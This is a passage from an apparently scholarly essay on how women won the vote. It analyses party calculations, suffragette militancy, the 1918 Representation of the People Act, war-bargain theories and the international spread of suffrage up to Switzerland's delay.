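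Suppose that 52 of 100 male voters are Liberals and 48 are Conservatives. If the law gives the vote to 100 women, 55 of them Liberals and 45 Conservatives, the Conservatives lose by 14 votes instead of 4. If it gives the vote to only the 30 richest women, 20 of whom are Conservatives, the Conservatives win by 68 to 62. A Liberal who believed in votes for women would therefore have a reason to oppose the limited law, and a Conservative who did would have a reason to oppose the broader one.

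Suffragists made similar calculations. Teele's *Forging the Franchise* finds that they wanted the vote for women whose politics resembled their own, and that where political divisions were too deep, some campaigned against their own enfranchisement. Where all men could vote, equality meant giving every woman the vote, and Teele thinks this made well-off women less willing to organise for it.

### The Conciliation Bills, 1910–1912

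In 1897, before campaigners began breaking windows, the House of Commons voted 228 to 157 to give a women's suffrage bill its second reading, which approved its general principle. But a bill from an ordinary member needed government time to go further, and the leaders of both main parties withheld it.

The National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies (NUWSS), formed in 1897 and led by Millicent Fawcett, lobbied MPs, held meetings and helped candidates who supported women's suffrage. The Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU), which Emmeline Pankhurst founded in 1903, heckled ministers and campaigned against every government candidate, even those who supported votes for women. Newspapers called its members suffragettes to distinguish them from the lawful suffragists.

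In 1910 MPs from all parties formed a Conciliation Committee and drafted a bill narrow enough for Conservatives to accept. It would have given the vote to about a million women, mostly widows and unmarried women who headed their own households. In July it passed its second reading by 299 votes to 189. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, Liberal ministers who said they favoured women's suffrage, spoke against it, partly because they expected such women to vote Conservative. H. H. Asquith, the Liberal prime minister, opposed women's suffrage altogether, and the bill went no further. A revised version easily passed its second reading in May 1911, but the Commons rejected a third version in March 1912.

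| Party | For, 1911 | Against, 1911 | For, 1912 | Against, 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 145 | 36 | 117 | 73 |
| Conservative | 53 | 43 | 63 | 114 |
| Irish Nationalist | 31 | 9 | 3 | 35 |
| Labour | 26 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 255 | 88 | 208 | 222 |

In early March 1912 the WSPU smashed hundreds of shop windows in the West End of London, and many people blamed it for the defeat of the women's suffrage bill. The Irish members changed their votes for a different reason. Asquith's government was about to introduce a bill for Irish self-government, and they feared that a quarrel over women's votes would split the cabinet and bring the government down. Their change alone moved the result by 54 votes, and the suffrage bill lost by 14. Some contemporaries also blamed a coal strike that kept several Labour members away, but Labour cast only one vote fewer than in 1911.

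Militancy may still have influenced the Liberals and Conservatives who changed sides or turned out to vote against the bill, but some of them had another motive. In November 1911 Asquith had announced a bill to give more men the vote, which members could amend to include women. Liberals who disliked the narrow bill could now wait for a wider one, and Conservatives had more reason to think that any concession would lead to universal suffrage. The bill lost by 14 votes, so militancy could have decided the result even if it made only eight members change sides.

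The wider bill also failed. In January 1913 the Speaker of the Commons ruled that adding votes for women would change it so much that a new bill would be needed, and the government withdrew it. In May another private member's bill for women's suffrage lost by 47 votes.

### Arson and hunger strikes

WSPU members had chosen prison over paying fines since 1905. In July 1909 the artist Marion Wallace Dunlop refused food in Holloway prison, and officials released her after 91 hours. Others copied her, and that September prison doctors began force-feeding hunger strikers liquid food through rubber tubes in the throat or nose while wardresses held them down. The WSPU stopped most militancy for much of 1910 to give the Conciliation Bill a chance, and resumed it when the government let the bill drop.

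Between 1912 and 1914 members of the Women's Social and Political Union burned empty houses, churches, railway stations and sports pavilions, cut telegraph wires and poured acid into postboxes. In February 1913 they bombed a house being built for Lloyd George. Two months later Parliament passed what became known as the Cat and Mouse Act, which let prisons release hunger strikers and take them back once they had recovered.

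Supporters of militancy argue that politicians and newspapers had ignored forty years of petitions, and that the NUWSS itself grew quickly only after the WSPU began to make news. Teele suggests that the militants also made the moderates look respectable, which gave leaders like Fawcett better access to the press and ministers. Force-feeding embarrassed a Liberal government that claimed to stand for individual freedom. Some historians add that by 1917 ministers did not want the campaign to start again after the war.

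But Parliament was further from passing a bill in 1913 than in 1910, and a government that gave way to arson would have invited more of it. Hostile crowds also attacked lawful suffragists, whom they often could not tell apart from WSPU members. The early disruption probably helped put the question on the agenda, since the 1908 and 1910 majorities came after it began and were larger than the one in 1897. The case for the arson is much weaker, because it was too limited to threaten the state and made it harder for sympathetic MPs to vote for reform.

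### The pact with Labour

The NUWSS had been on good terms with many Liberals, but the defeat of 1912 convinced its leaders that the goodwill of individual members would achieve little without a party's support. That January, the Labour party had resolved to oppose any franchise bill that left women out. In response, the NUWSS set up the Election Fighting Fund, which raised money and sent organisers to help Labour candidates. Teele (2014), in *Ordinary Democratization*, describes this as a trade in which Liberal suffragists gave Labour economic resources in return for its promise to push for reform. They needed a new ally because the Liberals in office saw reform as a disadvantage.

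The pact could hurt the Liberal government even where Labour had no chance of winning, because a Labour candidate took more votes from Liberals than from Conservatives. Labour and the Liberals mostly avoided running against each other. In 1912 the Conservatives took Crewe and Midlothian from the Liberals at by-elections in which the NUWSS was helping Labour. The WSPU also campaigned against Liberals, but it had no party to offer voters in their place.

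Democratic Audit's *Militancy shines on the big screen*, a summary of Teele's research, credits this alliance with getting women into the 1918 Act. Holton had reached a similar conclusion in a history of the provincial suffragists who tied the vote to labour's other demands. There is good evidence that the pact frightened Liberals, but its effect on the law is harder to establish, because war broke out before the general election at which the fund would have mattered most, and by 1918 a coalition was in power.

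### The pilgrimage of 1913

By 1914 the NUWSS had 496 societies and more than 50,000 paying members. Holton (1980), in *Feminism and Democracy*, counts over 80,000 supporters by including people enrolled as "Friends of Women's Suffrage". In the summer of 1913 the NUWSS sent marchers to London along several routes through England and Wales. It asked them to avoid disorder and to wear black, white, grey or navy so that its coloured ribbons would stand out. According to The National Archives' *The 1913 Suffrage Pilgrimage*, the march ended on 26 July with a rally of 50,000 in Hyde Park. Asquith agreed to meet a delegation afterwards.

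Morgan-Collins and Rueda (2023), in *Becoming political*, tested whether the march drew other women into politics. About a million women could already vote in local elections by 1900, so the registers for those elections show whether more women signed up. Morgan-Collins and Rueda used the 1911 to 1914 registers from four counties to compare 59 polling divisions within a kilometre of the route with 915 further away. They measured the share of all registered voters listed as "local electors only", the only category open to women.

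The share rose by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more near the route than elsewhere, on an average of about 16%. The increase disappeared beyond about two kilometres. Local newspapers circulated further, which suggests that meeting the marchers mattered more than reading about them. Men's registration for parliamentary elections did not change measurably. Places near the route and elsewhere had followed similar trends in 1911 and 1912, and the share did not rise in the same way along Roman roads that the marchers did not use, so the marchers' choice of busy roads probably does not explain the result.

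Officials compiled the registers and party agents chased up missing names, so a higher share of women on them does not always mean that more women came forward. In the published version of *Activism and the Electoral Participation of Women*, Rueda and Morgan Collins (2025) find no sign that politicians or other movements were responsible. The study does not test whether the march brought the parliamentary vote closer, but it supports one part of Teele's theory, that a suffrage movement could bring women to the polls for a party that wanted their votes.

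### American states, the pickets and the amendment

In most American states, male voters had to approve any change to the voting rules in a referendum. Carrie Chapman Catt, who led the largest suffrage organisation, later counted 56 referendum campaigns over about half a century. Suffragists lost most of them, often against opponents with money from the drink trade. Only Wyoming, Colorado, Utah and Idaho gave women full voting rights before 1910. Washington, California and several other western states followed, but in 1915 men in New York, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Massachusetts all voted no.

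McConnaughy criticizes explanations of suffrage reform for usually leaving out the legislative process, although a party that wants reform can still fail to pass it. The federal Constitution lets each state legislature decide how to choose the state's presidential electors, so a legislature could let women vote in presidential elections without having to win a referendum. Illinois did this in 1913.

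In 1916 Catt adopted her "Winning Plan", in which suffragists would pursue full voting rights where they could win a referendum and the right to vote for president elsewhere, then use the support of those states to pass a federal amendment. A congressman whose state let women vote would have to face them at the next election. McConnaughy counts thirty states that had given women significant access to the polls by 1920, six fewer than the thirty-six needed for ratification, so Teele overstates the plan's success a little in *What the movie Suffragette doesn't tell you* when she credits it with securing as many states as the amendment needed.

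Alice Paul, who had joined the WSPU while studying in Britain and been force-fed there, wanted to punish the party in power. In 1916 her supporters campaigned against Democrats in the western states, but President Woodrow Wilson won ten of the twelve states where women could vote for president. From January 1917 her National Woman's Party picketed the White House in silence. After the United States entered the war, some pickets carried banners comparing Wilson to the Kaiser, crowds attacked them, and the police began making arrests. In the autumn prison doctors force-fed pickets who refused to eat, and in late November the authorities released them.

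On 9 January 1918 Wilson endorsed the amendment, and the next day the House passed it by 274 votes to 136, exactly the two-thirds it needed. Three years earlier the House had rejected it by 204 to 174. The pickets may have helped by making the question hard to ignore and making Catt look reasonable, as Teele suggests of militants generally. But two months earlier New York's men had approved women's suffrage in a second referendum, so the state's 43 representatives would soon face women voters. Republicans and Democrats held almost the same number of seats, which gave both parties a reason to care about those voters. Republicans voted for the amendment by 165 to 33. Democrats, many of them from southern states that resisted any federal control over who could vote, backed it by only 104 to 102.

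The Senate fell two votes short of passing the amendment in October 1918. Catt's organisation then campaigned against four senators who had opposed it, and two lost their seats. A new Congress with a Republican majority passed the amendment in June 1919. It still needed ratification by 36 states, and in August 1920 Tennessee's lower house approved it by 49 to 47 because Harry Burn, a 24-year-old Republican, changed his vote after getting a letter from his mother. This is a rare documented case of persuasion, since Burn believed that voters in his district opposed the amendment and he faced an election that autumn. The Nineteenth Amendment forbade states to deny the vote because of sex, but southern states still had other ways of keeping Black women from voting.

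### What parties expected, and how women voted

France had manhood suffrage and close elections, but women did not get the vote until 1944. In May 1919 the Chamber of Deputies voted for women's suffrage by more than three to one, but in November 1922 the Senate refused, by 156 votes to 134, even to discuss the details. The Radicals, who were strong in the Senate, had fought for decades to reduce the Catholic Church's power over schools and government, and they feared that women would vote as their priests advised. The Chamber voted for reform several more times, with no votes against in 1936, and the Senate let each bill lapse. Some deputies may have voted yes because they knew the Senate would block the reform. Charles de Gaulle's provisional government gave women the vote by decree when neither chamber was sitting.

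France is strong evidence for Teele's theory, because the Radicals said beforehand how they expected women to vote. The fear that women's votes might help the Republic's enemies also divided the suffragists. Teele finds that the conflict between Church and Republic made it hard for French women to work together, and some republican feminists hesitated to ask for the vote.

Germany's Social Democrats had reason for the same fear, but they had demanded votes for women since 1891 and introduced them within weeks of taking power in the revolution of November 1918. Munich's Catholics turned out promptly, and bavarikon's *The Introduction of Women's Suffrage* describes a photograph of nuns on their way to a polling station in January 1919.

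Bühler and Sabet's *Female Enfranchisement and the Conservative Voting Gap* (2026) studies a 1924 election in Munich, where officials counted men's and women's ballots separately in each precinct. Women's support for the Catholic centre parties was ten percentage points higher than men's. The difference did not follow economic conditions, but it was larger where more women were Catholic. A rise of one standard deviation in the Catholic share went with a 4.4-point rise in support for those parties. The Social Democrats struggled to win women's votes, although women were generally poorer than men and the party offered them more materially.

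The figures compare neighbourhoods, so they show only indirectly how individual Catholics voted, and Munich was more Catholic than most of Germany. *Housewives to the Ballot Boxes*, from German History in Documents and Images, notes that women nationally leaned towards moderate and Christian parties but also voted for the Social Democrats. A separate paper, Bühler and Sabet's *Elite Reform and Mass Resistance* (2025), finds that Munich precincts with more elite women supported the social-liberal party that had long backed women's rights, while precincts with more non-elite women moved towards nationalists who promoted traditional roles. The paper argues that elite activists had won a reform that most women did not support.

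The Social Democrats' decision is therefore better evidence of conviction than most reforms in this period. The party may have misjudged how poor women would vote, but it could see the risk and kept its promise when it had the power to break it. The French Radicals also professed equality but refused women the vote.

Women's votes helped Liberal and Labour parties in four of five countries, according to a conference paper that Morgan-Collins co-wrote. It compared districts before and after reform in Norway, the United States, Sweden, Canada and Britain. British Conservatives passed the 1928 law giving women the vote on the same terms as men, and Labour became the largest party at the election a year later.

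### A worldwide comparison

Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* tested whether the vote was extended to women for different reasons than to poorer men. The test leaves out countries such as the United States, where the rules differed greatly between regions. Extensions to poorer men tended to follow unrest, and Przeworski concludes that the poor won the vote by threatening revolution. Extensions to women seem to have depended on electoral considerations instead. In his account, poorer men entered politics first, and the parties that organised them then saw women's votes as a way to gain an advantage over each other.

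This fits Britain, where years of arson won nothing from Parliament and the parties argued over which women should get the vote. It is less secure as a general rule. The test measures unrest by strikes, riots and demonstrations, mostly from after the First World War, when many countries had already given poorer men the vote. Part of the evidence for electoral motives is what politicians said, and they had reasons to justify their votes in terms their own party would accept.

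Other researchers have found that welfare spending rose in the United States and Switzerland when women gained the vote. Przeworski says this does not prove that the men who supported reform wanted more welfare spending. If the finding is right, it weakens Acemoglu and Robinson's reason for leaving women out of their theory.

A larger gap is that, as Teele points out, nobody has good figures for the size of suffrage movements across countries, so a worldwide test cannot include them. DuBois objects to the idea that governments "granted" women the vote, because in the great majority of countries a women's movement had demanded it first. In some countries, such as Turkey, women gained the vote without a mass campaign. Where there was a movement, a test that measures parties but not the movement will credit parties with whatever the movement did to make women's votes worth competing for.

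## Military service and the vote, 1860s–1945

When Britain went to war in August 1914, Parliament had rejected every bill for women's suffrage, and about two in five men could not vote either. In February 1918, before the war ended, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and to more than eight million women. The war-bargain theory, in which governments trade the vote for military service, fits the extension to men much better than the extension to women.

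### Why a pension might not be enough

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) argue in *War and Endogenous Democracy* that conscripts need a reason to fight hard, because officers cannot watch everyone in battle. In their model, a rich minority can promise its soldiers either money or the vote. If the rich break the promise, the soldiers refuse to fight the next war. That threat is strong just after a war, when another is likely, and weak after years of peace.

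The imaginary country used earlier to explain the 1832 reform shows how this works. A rich person there has an income of 16 a year and would lose 24 over a lifetime to the 20% tax that poor voters set. Suppose soldiers will fight only if they expect nearly all the proceeds of that tax every year, in peace and war. Suppose the chance of a new war is one in two in the period after a war and one in twenty once peace has settled. Losing a war permanently reduces everyone's income.

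| Income lost through defeat | Expected cost to a rich person of breaking the promise just after a war | Expected cost once peace has settled | What the rich can credibly promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 | 9 | Nothing |
| 40% | 34 | 18 | The vote |
| 60% | 51 | 27 | Money |

Keeping the promise costs about 24. In the middle row, the rich would pay while another war seemed likely and stop once it did not, and the soldiers know this. But just after the war, the rich would rather grant the vote, which they cannot take back, than risk defeat. In the bottom row, the rich would lose so much from defeat that the soldiers can trust a promise of money, which costs the rich slightly less than the vote. So the model predicts that the rich extend the vote when the threat is moderate. If every period of peace were equally dangerous, a promise of money would be as believable as a promise of the vote,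 and the vote would add nothing.

Ticchi and Vindigni use differences in exposure to war to explain why Prussia, which had no natural frontiers, gave its soldiers social reforms instead of political power. Prussia abolished serfdom in 1807, introduced compulsory military service in 1814 and, as part of the German Empire, set up sickness, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s. Britain and the United States, protected by the sea, extended the vote. Latin American countries fought few large wars in the twentieth century, and their elites conceded little social reform or political power.

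Ticchi and Vindigni have no measure of the threat apart from the outcome. France was about as exposed as Germany, yet it had manhood suffrage from 1848. Their model also assumes that governments cannot change the franchise during a war, but Britain did. They suggest that Germany might have become democratic even if it had won in 1918, because the Kaiser had promised to reform Prussia's unequal voting system after the war. But the Prussian lower house rejected equal votes in the spring of 1918, when victory still looked possible, and Prussians gained them only through the revolution that November.

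### Payment or fear

Armed men might also win the vote by frightening the government. Conscription brings large numbers of discontented men together and teaches them to use weapons. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) looks for evidence that would distinguish this threat from a bargain in which governments grant the vote in return for service. If there is a bargain, governments should extend the vote to men, mostly during wars, when soldiers are risking their lives. If governments fear their soldiers, reform should come just after a war, because men who mutiny at the front still face the enemy. It should also include other democratic changes, such as ending a king's control over ministers.

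Ingesson and colleagues combined a list of countries that relied on conscription with Przeworski's data on the franchise. They excluded years in which a country already let all men vote, leaving 1,371 country-years and 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men, the earliest in Portugal in 1834 and the latest in Brazil in 1985. After allowing for income, economic growth, urbanisation, land ownership and revenue from oil and minerals, they estimated that the chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5% in countries without conscription, whether or not they were at war. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime.

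They found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, even immediately after wars, or between conscription and reforms that gave the vote only to women. This is compatible with Przeworski's finding that the size of the army never matters, since here too a conscript army made little difference until it had to fight.

The wartime figure rests on few cases. The estimate with all the controls uses 837 country-years, about one in seven of them just after a year of war, which suggests roughly a dozen wartime reforms. Ingesson and colleagues describe checks that account for lasting differences between countries, but not for shocks that hit many countries at once, such as the Russian revolution of 1917. Their evidence against the threat theory is also weaker than it looks, because Acemoglu and Robinson's version is about the franchise itself, and only three of the transitions to democracy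 in the data came in the same year as an extension of the vote.

Germany is a poor example of the result Ingesson and colleagues report. Bismarck gave all men in northern Germany the vote in 1867, as a move against the liberals, but they say he gave all men the vote in 1871, after the war with France.

Canada is a better example, although the government there was also seeking party advantage. In 1917 the government, which needed to win an election over conscription, gave the vote to everyone in the armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and men under 21. A second law gave it to the wives, mothers and sisters of soldiers serving overseas, and took it from conscientious objectors and many citizens born in enemy countries. The government won the election that December.

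### Britain's Speaker's Conference

Before 1914 most British voters qualified as householders, which required living in the same place for a year. Soldiers who left for France dropped off the register, as did munitions workers who moved to new factories. By 1916 a general election was overdue, and some Conservatives demanded votes for all servicemen. Asquith, the prime minister, replied that if service earned the vote, women could make the same claim.

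The government passed the problem to a conference of 32 MPs and peers, chaired by James Lowther, the Speaker of the Commons. It met about 26 times between October 1916 and the end of January 1917, according to Asquith in Hansard's *Mr. Speaker's Services*. It proposed a simple test of six months' residence for men. UK Parliament's *Conference members* counts about 17 supporters of women's suffrage and 10 opponents. Lowther left women's suffrage until the members had agreed on everything else, according to UK Vote 100's *The Burning Question* (2017). When three opponents left in December, he replaced them with supporters.

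The conference reported on 27 January 1917, about six weeks before the tsar fell, so the Russian revolution cannot have produced the scheme, though it may have helped get it through Parliament.

The government had also been conscripting men for a year by then, so it was not offering the vote to get soldiers, as governments do in Ticchi and Vindigni's model. The reform looks more like something owed to men who had already served. Lloyd George, who was prime minister when the Act passed, wrote in 1923 that conscription had shown the country the injustice of making men "risk their lives for a policy which they had no share in fashioning" (quoted in Ingesson and colleagues). He had an interest in presenting his own law favorably, so his account should be read with some caution.

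In March 1917 the MP Sir J. D. Rees asked ministers to consider limiting reform to fighting men (Hansard, 1917). Parliament instead gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, including miners and engineers whom the government had kept at home. But men who had served could vote at 19, and conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years unless they had done approved work.

### The women the Act left out

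Under the Representation of the People Act of 1918, a woman could vote if she was over 30 and either she or her husband qualified for the local government register, usually by occupying a home. Women graduates over 30 could also vote for the university seats. These rules took no account of war work, so a 22-year-old munitions worker living in a hostel still could not vote.

The higher age limit for women is hard to explain as a reward for service, because the conference chose it by how many women it would admit. UK Parliament's *The Burning Question* says that each limit members considered seemed to admit either too many women or too few for them to agree. In Hansard's *Clause 4 Franchises (Women)*, an MP recalled that every age from 25 to 40 had found supporters. Women outnumbered men in the adult population, and the war was widening the gap, so equal terms would have made women a majority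 of voters. They became the majority when Parliament equalised the rules in 1928.

Willoughby Dickinson, a Liberal who had long supported women's suffrage, proposed a limited women's vote for occupiers and the wives of occupiers, and the conference approved it by only nine votes to eight. Papers Past's *Women's Franchise* reports that Charlotte Despard, of the Women's Freedom League, called the limits "too absurd" and expected little support for them in Parliament. Fawcett's NUWSS accepted them as the best terms available. In June 1917 the Commons approved votes for women by 385 to 55.

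Some MPs said that the war had changed their minds. Asquith, who had blocked women's suffrage as prime minister, told the Commons that women had "worked out their own salvation", as quoted by Century Ireland. He was out of office by then and had little obvious to gain. Other opponents were not persuaded. In another debate recorded in Hansard, Colonel Chaloner praised women's war work but denied that it was a reason to change the opinion he had held a year earlier.

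Major Hunt's amendment, reprinted in *The Fight For Women's Rights*, came much closer to exchanging the vote for service. It would have given a vote for life to any woman of 19 or over who had served abroad in the war, but the Act did not include it.

Most British MPs already supported women's suffrage before the First World War, but the parties' electoral calculations had held it back. The war broke this deadlock. In 1917 the parties in the coalition government could share the electoral risk, and the government needed a new electoral register anyway. Women's war work also gave former opponents a respectable reason to give way.

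### Did war help women elsewhere?

Hicks (2013), in *War and the political zeitgeist*, found that, after controlling for other common explanations, twentieth-century countries that fought foreign wars were more than twice as likely to give women the vote afterwards. He thinks national unity, ideological fervour and the wish to look good abroad best explain the link. The findings of Ingesson and colleagues seem to contradict this, possibly because they tested conscription rather than war in general and counted only reforms that gave the vote to women alone. Their test of women's suffrage therefore leaves out laws like Britain's, which enfranchised poorer men and women together.

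Hicks's result does not prove that women earned the vote by their work, because the world wars also destroyed empires and created new states, which wrote new constitutions. In September 1918, President Wilson told the US Senate, "We have made partners of the women in this war", and asked it to pass the suffrage amendment. The amendment failed there the next day.

War can also weaken a suffrage movement. In *One Question at a Time*, Calder (2024) matched about a million Union soldiers of the American Civil War to their home towns and compared each town's casualties with the petitions for women's suffrage it later sent to Congress. Towns where casualties were one standard deviation higher sent 31% fewer petitions. To separate the effect of casualties from other differences between towns, Calder used the number of days each town's men had spent in the thirteen deadliest battles, which depended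 largely on where the army sent them.

After the Civil War, newspapers in the towns that had lost the most men gave more coverage to meetings for Black rights and less to women's meetings. Calder suggests that people there felt closer to the cause their men had died for. Black men had fought too, and their service became an argument for the Fifteenth Amendment. Newspapers in these towns also used more hostile language about women's rights, and the towns had more churchgoers. Both findings fit a second explanation, that grief made people cling to traditional roles.

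Women's volunteer work for the Union seems to have increased support for suffrage. Petroff (2023), in *Mobilizing the Home Front*, found that places where women did this work were more likely to petition for suffrage afterwards.

A study of Germany in the First World War also suggests that running things mattered more than suffering. *Missing Men and Women's Demand for Political Representation* (Boelmann and Stapper, 2026) counts local suffrage clubs, whose members had good reason to close them because the Kaiser had called for a halt to party politics. The number of counties with a club fell from 108 to 85 during the war. Women in the quarter of counties that lost the largest share of their men were 3.8 percentage points more likely to keep a club open than women in the quarter that lost the smallest share, a difference equal to 37% of the usual level.

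The effect appeared only where women had also run war relief through the National Women's Service, and it was not much larger where more women had taken paid jobs. Charitable and professional women's associations showed no such pattern. After 1918, women in counties with a club and many absent men were more likely to stand for parliament and to vote. These results concern women's demand for the vote and don't explain why German women gained it, since that happened through a revolution that the clubs did not start.

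### Belligerents that refused and neutrals that did not

France lost about 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War, and its Senate still refused women the vote in 1922. All French men could already vote before the war, so the government had no new voting rights to offer its soldiers, and appeals to women's war work did not overcome the Radicals' fear of Catholic voters. Belgium ended its system of extra votes for some men in 1919, but among women it gave the national vote only to some widows and mothers of men killed in the war and to women the Germans had imprisoned for patriotic acts. Other Belgian women did not get the national vote until 1948.

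Ticchi and Vindigni list dates as evidence that universal suffrage tends to follow major wars. The list includes Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Sweden, with dates between 1915 and 1919, but all four were neutral in the First World War. Norway had completed universal suffrage in 1913, before the war began. The neutral countries did call up conscripts to guard their borders, so their governments may also have felt they owed soldiers something. But these men did not die in large numbers, and Ingesson and colleagues find that fighting is what matters.

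### How long governments needed mass armies

The war bargain also depends on armies that need millions of men. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that such armies existed only for a fairly short period. Before railways, an army had to live off the land it marched through, and one numbering in the millions would have starved. Army sizes rose sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war, and fell after about 1970, as guided missiles let states strike from a distance with fewer soldiers. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army, brought no clear increase in army size across the great powers.

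Onorato and colleagues consider whether states built more railways because they wanted large armies. They argue that governments expecting war usually took over railways or influenced their routes but, with few exceptions, did not build more track. They acknowledge that the evidence on missiles is weaker. Nationalism seems to have made men more willing to serve, but it made armies much larger only once railways could carry and feed the troops.

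If this account is right, the period in which poor men could use military service to bargain for the vote lasted little more than a century. American campaigners argued near the end of that period, in the 1960s, that men old enough to fight were old enough to vote.

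## The spread of women's votes between countries, and Switzerland's delay to 1990

In 1880 almost no woman anywhere could vote in a national election. By 1930, by Teele's count, more than thirty countries let women vote on the same terms as men. Every new constitution since 1950 that gave men the vote has included women too. Governments probably influenced one another, since so many made the same decision within a few decades. Campaigners, socialist parties, treaties and occupying armies helped spread the reform between countries. Swiss men did not agree to let women vote in national elections until 1971, although neighbouring countries had set the example half a century earlier.

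### How the demand travelled

An envoy of the American Woman's Christian Temperance Union toured New Zealand in 1885. Women there organised for temperance after the tour, and their petition helped to win the vote in 1893. In 1904 suffragists from several countries founded the International Woman Suffrage Alliance in Berlin, with Carrie Chapman Catt as president. The Alliance had no power over governments, but its journal and its congresses, held every few years, let campaigners in one country copy arguments and tactics from another.

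Socialists had their own network, the Second International, which linked labour parties across Europe and resolved in 1907 that its members should fight for votes for all women. Clara Zetkin, the German who led its women's conference, refused to work with the Alliance, whose societies asked for the vote on the same terms as men even where only propertied men had it. In 1911 socialist women held the first International Women's Day, in Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, with the vote as a main demand.

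Finland became the first country in Europe to let women vote in national elections, more because of a threat of revolution than because of foreign example. In 1905 a general strike spread there from Russia, whose tsar ruled Finland as a self-governing grand duchy. He conceded a new parliament, and a law of 1906, which Teele misdates to 1911, gave the vote to men and women aged 24 and over. At the first election, in March 1907, women won 19 of the 200 seats.

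In the Americas, women pressed for their rights at meetings of governments. At the Pan-American Conference of 1923, a Guatemalan delegate, Máximo Soto Hall, made an unexpected proposal on women's rights, and after Chilean women lobbied the delegates, the conference agreed to study the question. The next conference, at Havana in 1928, had no women delegates, but women from several countries petitioned and demonstrated until the conference let eight of them speak. It then created the Inter-American Commission of Women, the first intergovernmental body devoted to women's rights.

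The commission's first chair, Doris Stevens, belonged to Alice Paul's National Woman's Party and wanted an equal rights treaty that would put pressure on her own government in Washington. Zoila Aurora Cáceres, a Peruvian suffragist, thought the commission would have achieved more by quietly pressing the smaller countries. In 1933 the governments declined the treaty and recommended equal political rights as far as each country's circumstances conveniently allowed. The United States tried to close the commission at the same conference, but every Latin American delegation except Argentina's voted to keep it.

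The conferences helped campaigns at home, but results varied. Cuban suffrage groups grew quickly after the Havana meeting, and Cuban women gained the vote in 1934, during a political upheaval. Peruvian women used the 1938 conference in Lima to revive their campaign and collected nearly 5,000 signatures, but they did not gain the vote until 1955, when the dictator Manuel Odría expected women to vote for him. In the 1940s, left-leaning governments in Peru and Mexico had held back because they expected women to vote against them. The commission could give campaigners an occasion and a text to quote, but governments still weighed the electoral effects in the way Teele describes.

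Feminists from this network then helped shape the United Nations. Marino, in a dissertation on Pan-American feminism, credits them with a crucial role at the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded it. In 1952 the UN adopted the Convention on the Political Rights of Women, which entitles women to vote in all elections on equal terms with men. The convention bound only the states that joined it, and Switzerland stayed out of the UN until 2002.

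Conquerors did not need to persuade voters or parliaments to give women the vote. Japanese women first voted in 1946, under American occupation, and the constitution of 1947 secured the right. Colonial governments were less consistent. France kept the vote from Muslim women in Algeria until 1958, fourteen years after it gave French women the vote. Women in Northern Nigeria could not vote under British rule and gained the right only in the 1970s, well after independence.

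### Four routes to the vote

Teele sorts 177 countries by how women gained the vote. The percentages add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Route | What happened | Share of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Some men could vote first, and the law later admitted women | 44% |
| Imposed | A colonial power or an occupying army decided | 28% |
| Universal | Men and women gained the vote together, the first time anyone did | 15% |
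| Hybrid | Some men voted early, and a new constitution after a change of regime admitted everyone | 14% |

The gradual route was the usual one in Europe, the Americas and the Middle East. Imposition was the most common route in sub-Saharan Africa and in East Asia and the Pacific. Teele's theory of party competition is about the gradual route, so more than half of the world's countries need another explanation. Teele says scholars know far less about imposed suffrage than they should.

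The categories also hide some local campaigning. Japanese women had campaigned for the vote since the early 1920s, and in 1931 the lower house of parliament passed a bill to let them vote in local elections, which the upper house rejected. Women's suffrage therefore had many supporters in Japan before the occupation.

### Did world opinion replace domestic politics?

*The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) is the best-known attempt to measure foreign influence, covering 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. It uses event-history analysis, which follows each country year by year until women gain the vote, to estimate how conditions at home and abroad changed the chance of reform in any given year. Over the century, national politics and organisations had less influence, while links with other countries mattered more. Ramirez and colleagues conclude that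 votes for women became a taken-for-granted part of being a nation state.

This fits Teele's observation about constitutions since 1950. A government seeking recognition for a new state in 1960 had models to copy, and nearly all of them gave women the vote. But the countries still without women's suffrage in 1960 also differed from those of 1910. Many were new states with no established male electorate and no old parties protecting their seats. Domestic opposition may have mattered less because late reformers faced less of it, rather than because international opinion had grown strong enough to overcome it.

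Common shocks are a second difficulty. If two neighbours reform in the same year, one may have copied the other, or the same event may have prompted both. Hicks's results suggest that war can do this, and the essay *War, revolution, and the expansion of women's political representation* adds revolutions, civil wars and the break-up of empires. Each of these can affect a whole region at once.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that a country has a 2% chance of giving women the vote in an ordinary year and a 20% chance in the year after a great war, that one year in ten follows a great war, and that countries have no influence on their neighbours. Over all years, the chance of reform is 3.8%. But if the country next door has just reformed, the year is probably a post-war one (a 53% chance), and the chance of reform at home rises to about 11.5%. A researcher who did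 not know about the war would find that reform next door triples the chance of reform at home, even though neither country influenced the other.

Researchers can allow for events that affect every country in the same year. They have more trouble with events such as the fall of the Habsburg Empire, which affected a group of neighbouring countries whose people were also reading each other's newspapers. *The International Women's Movement and Women's Political Representation, 1893–2003* (Paxton, Hughes and Green, 2006) tried to measure the source of the influence more directly, by examining how the growth of the international women's movement affected the vote, and later the election of women to parliament, in more than 150 countries. However, the movement's growth over time is weak evidence of its influence, because girls' schooling and women's paid work were growing over much of the same century.

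A stricter test needs a country that had the foreign example without the shocks. Switzerland comes close.

### A country where men had to agree

Switzerland stayed neutral in both world wars, kept the same federal state from 1848 onwards, and never had an occupier to rewrite its laws. Its four large neighbours had all given women the vote by the end of the Second World War, Germany and Austria in 1918, France in 1944 and Italy in 1945. Switzerland had given the vote to all men in 1848, earlier than almost anywhere else.

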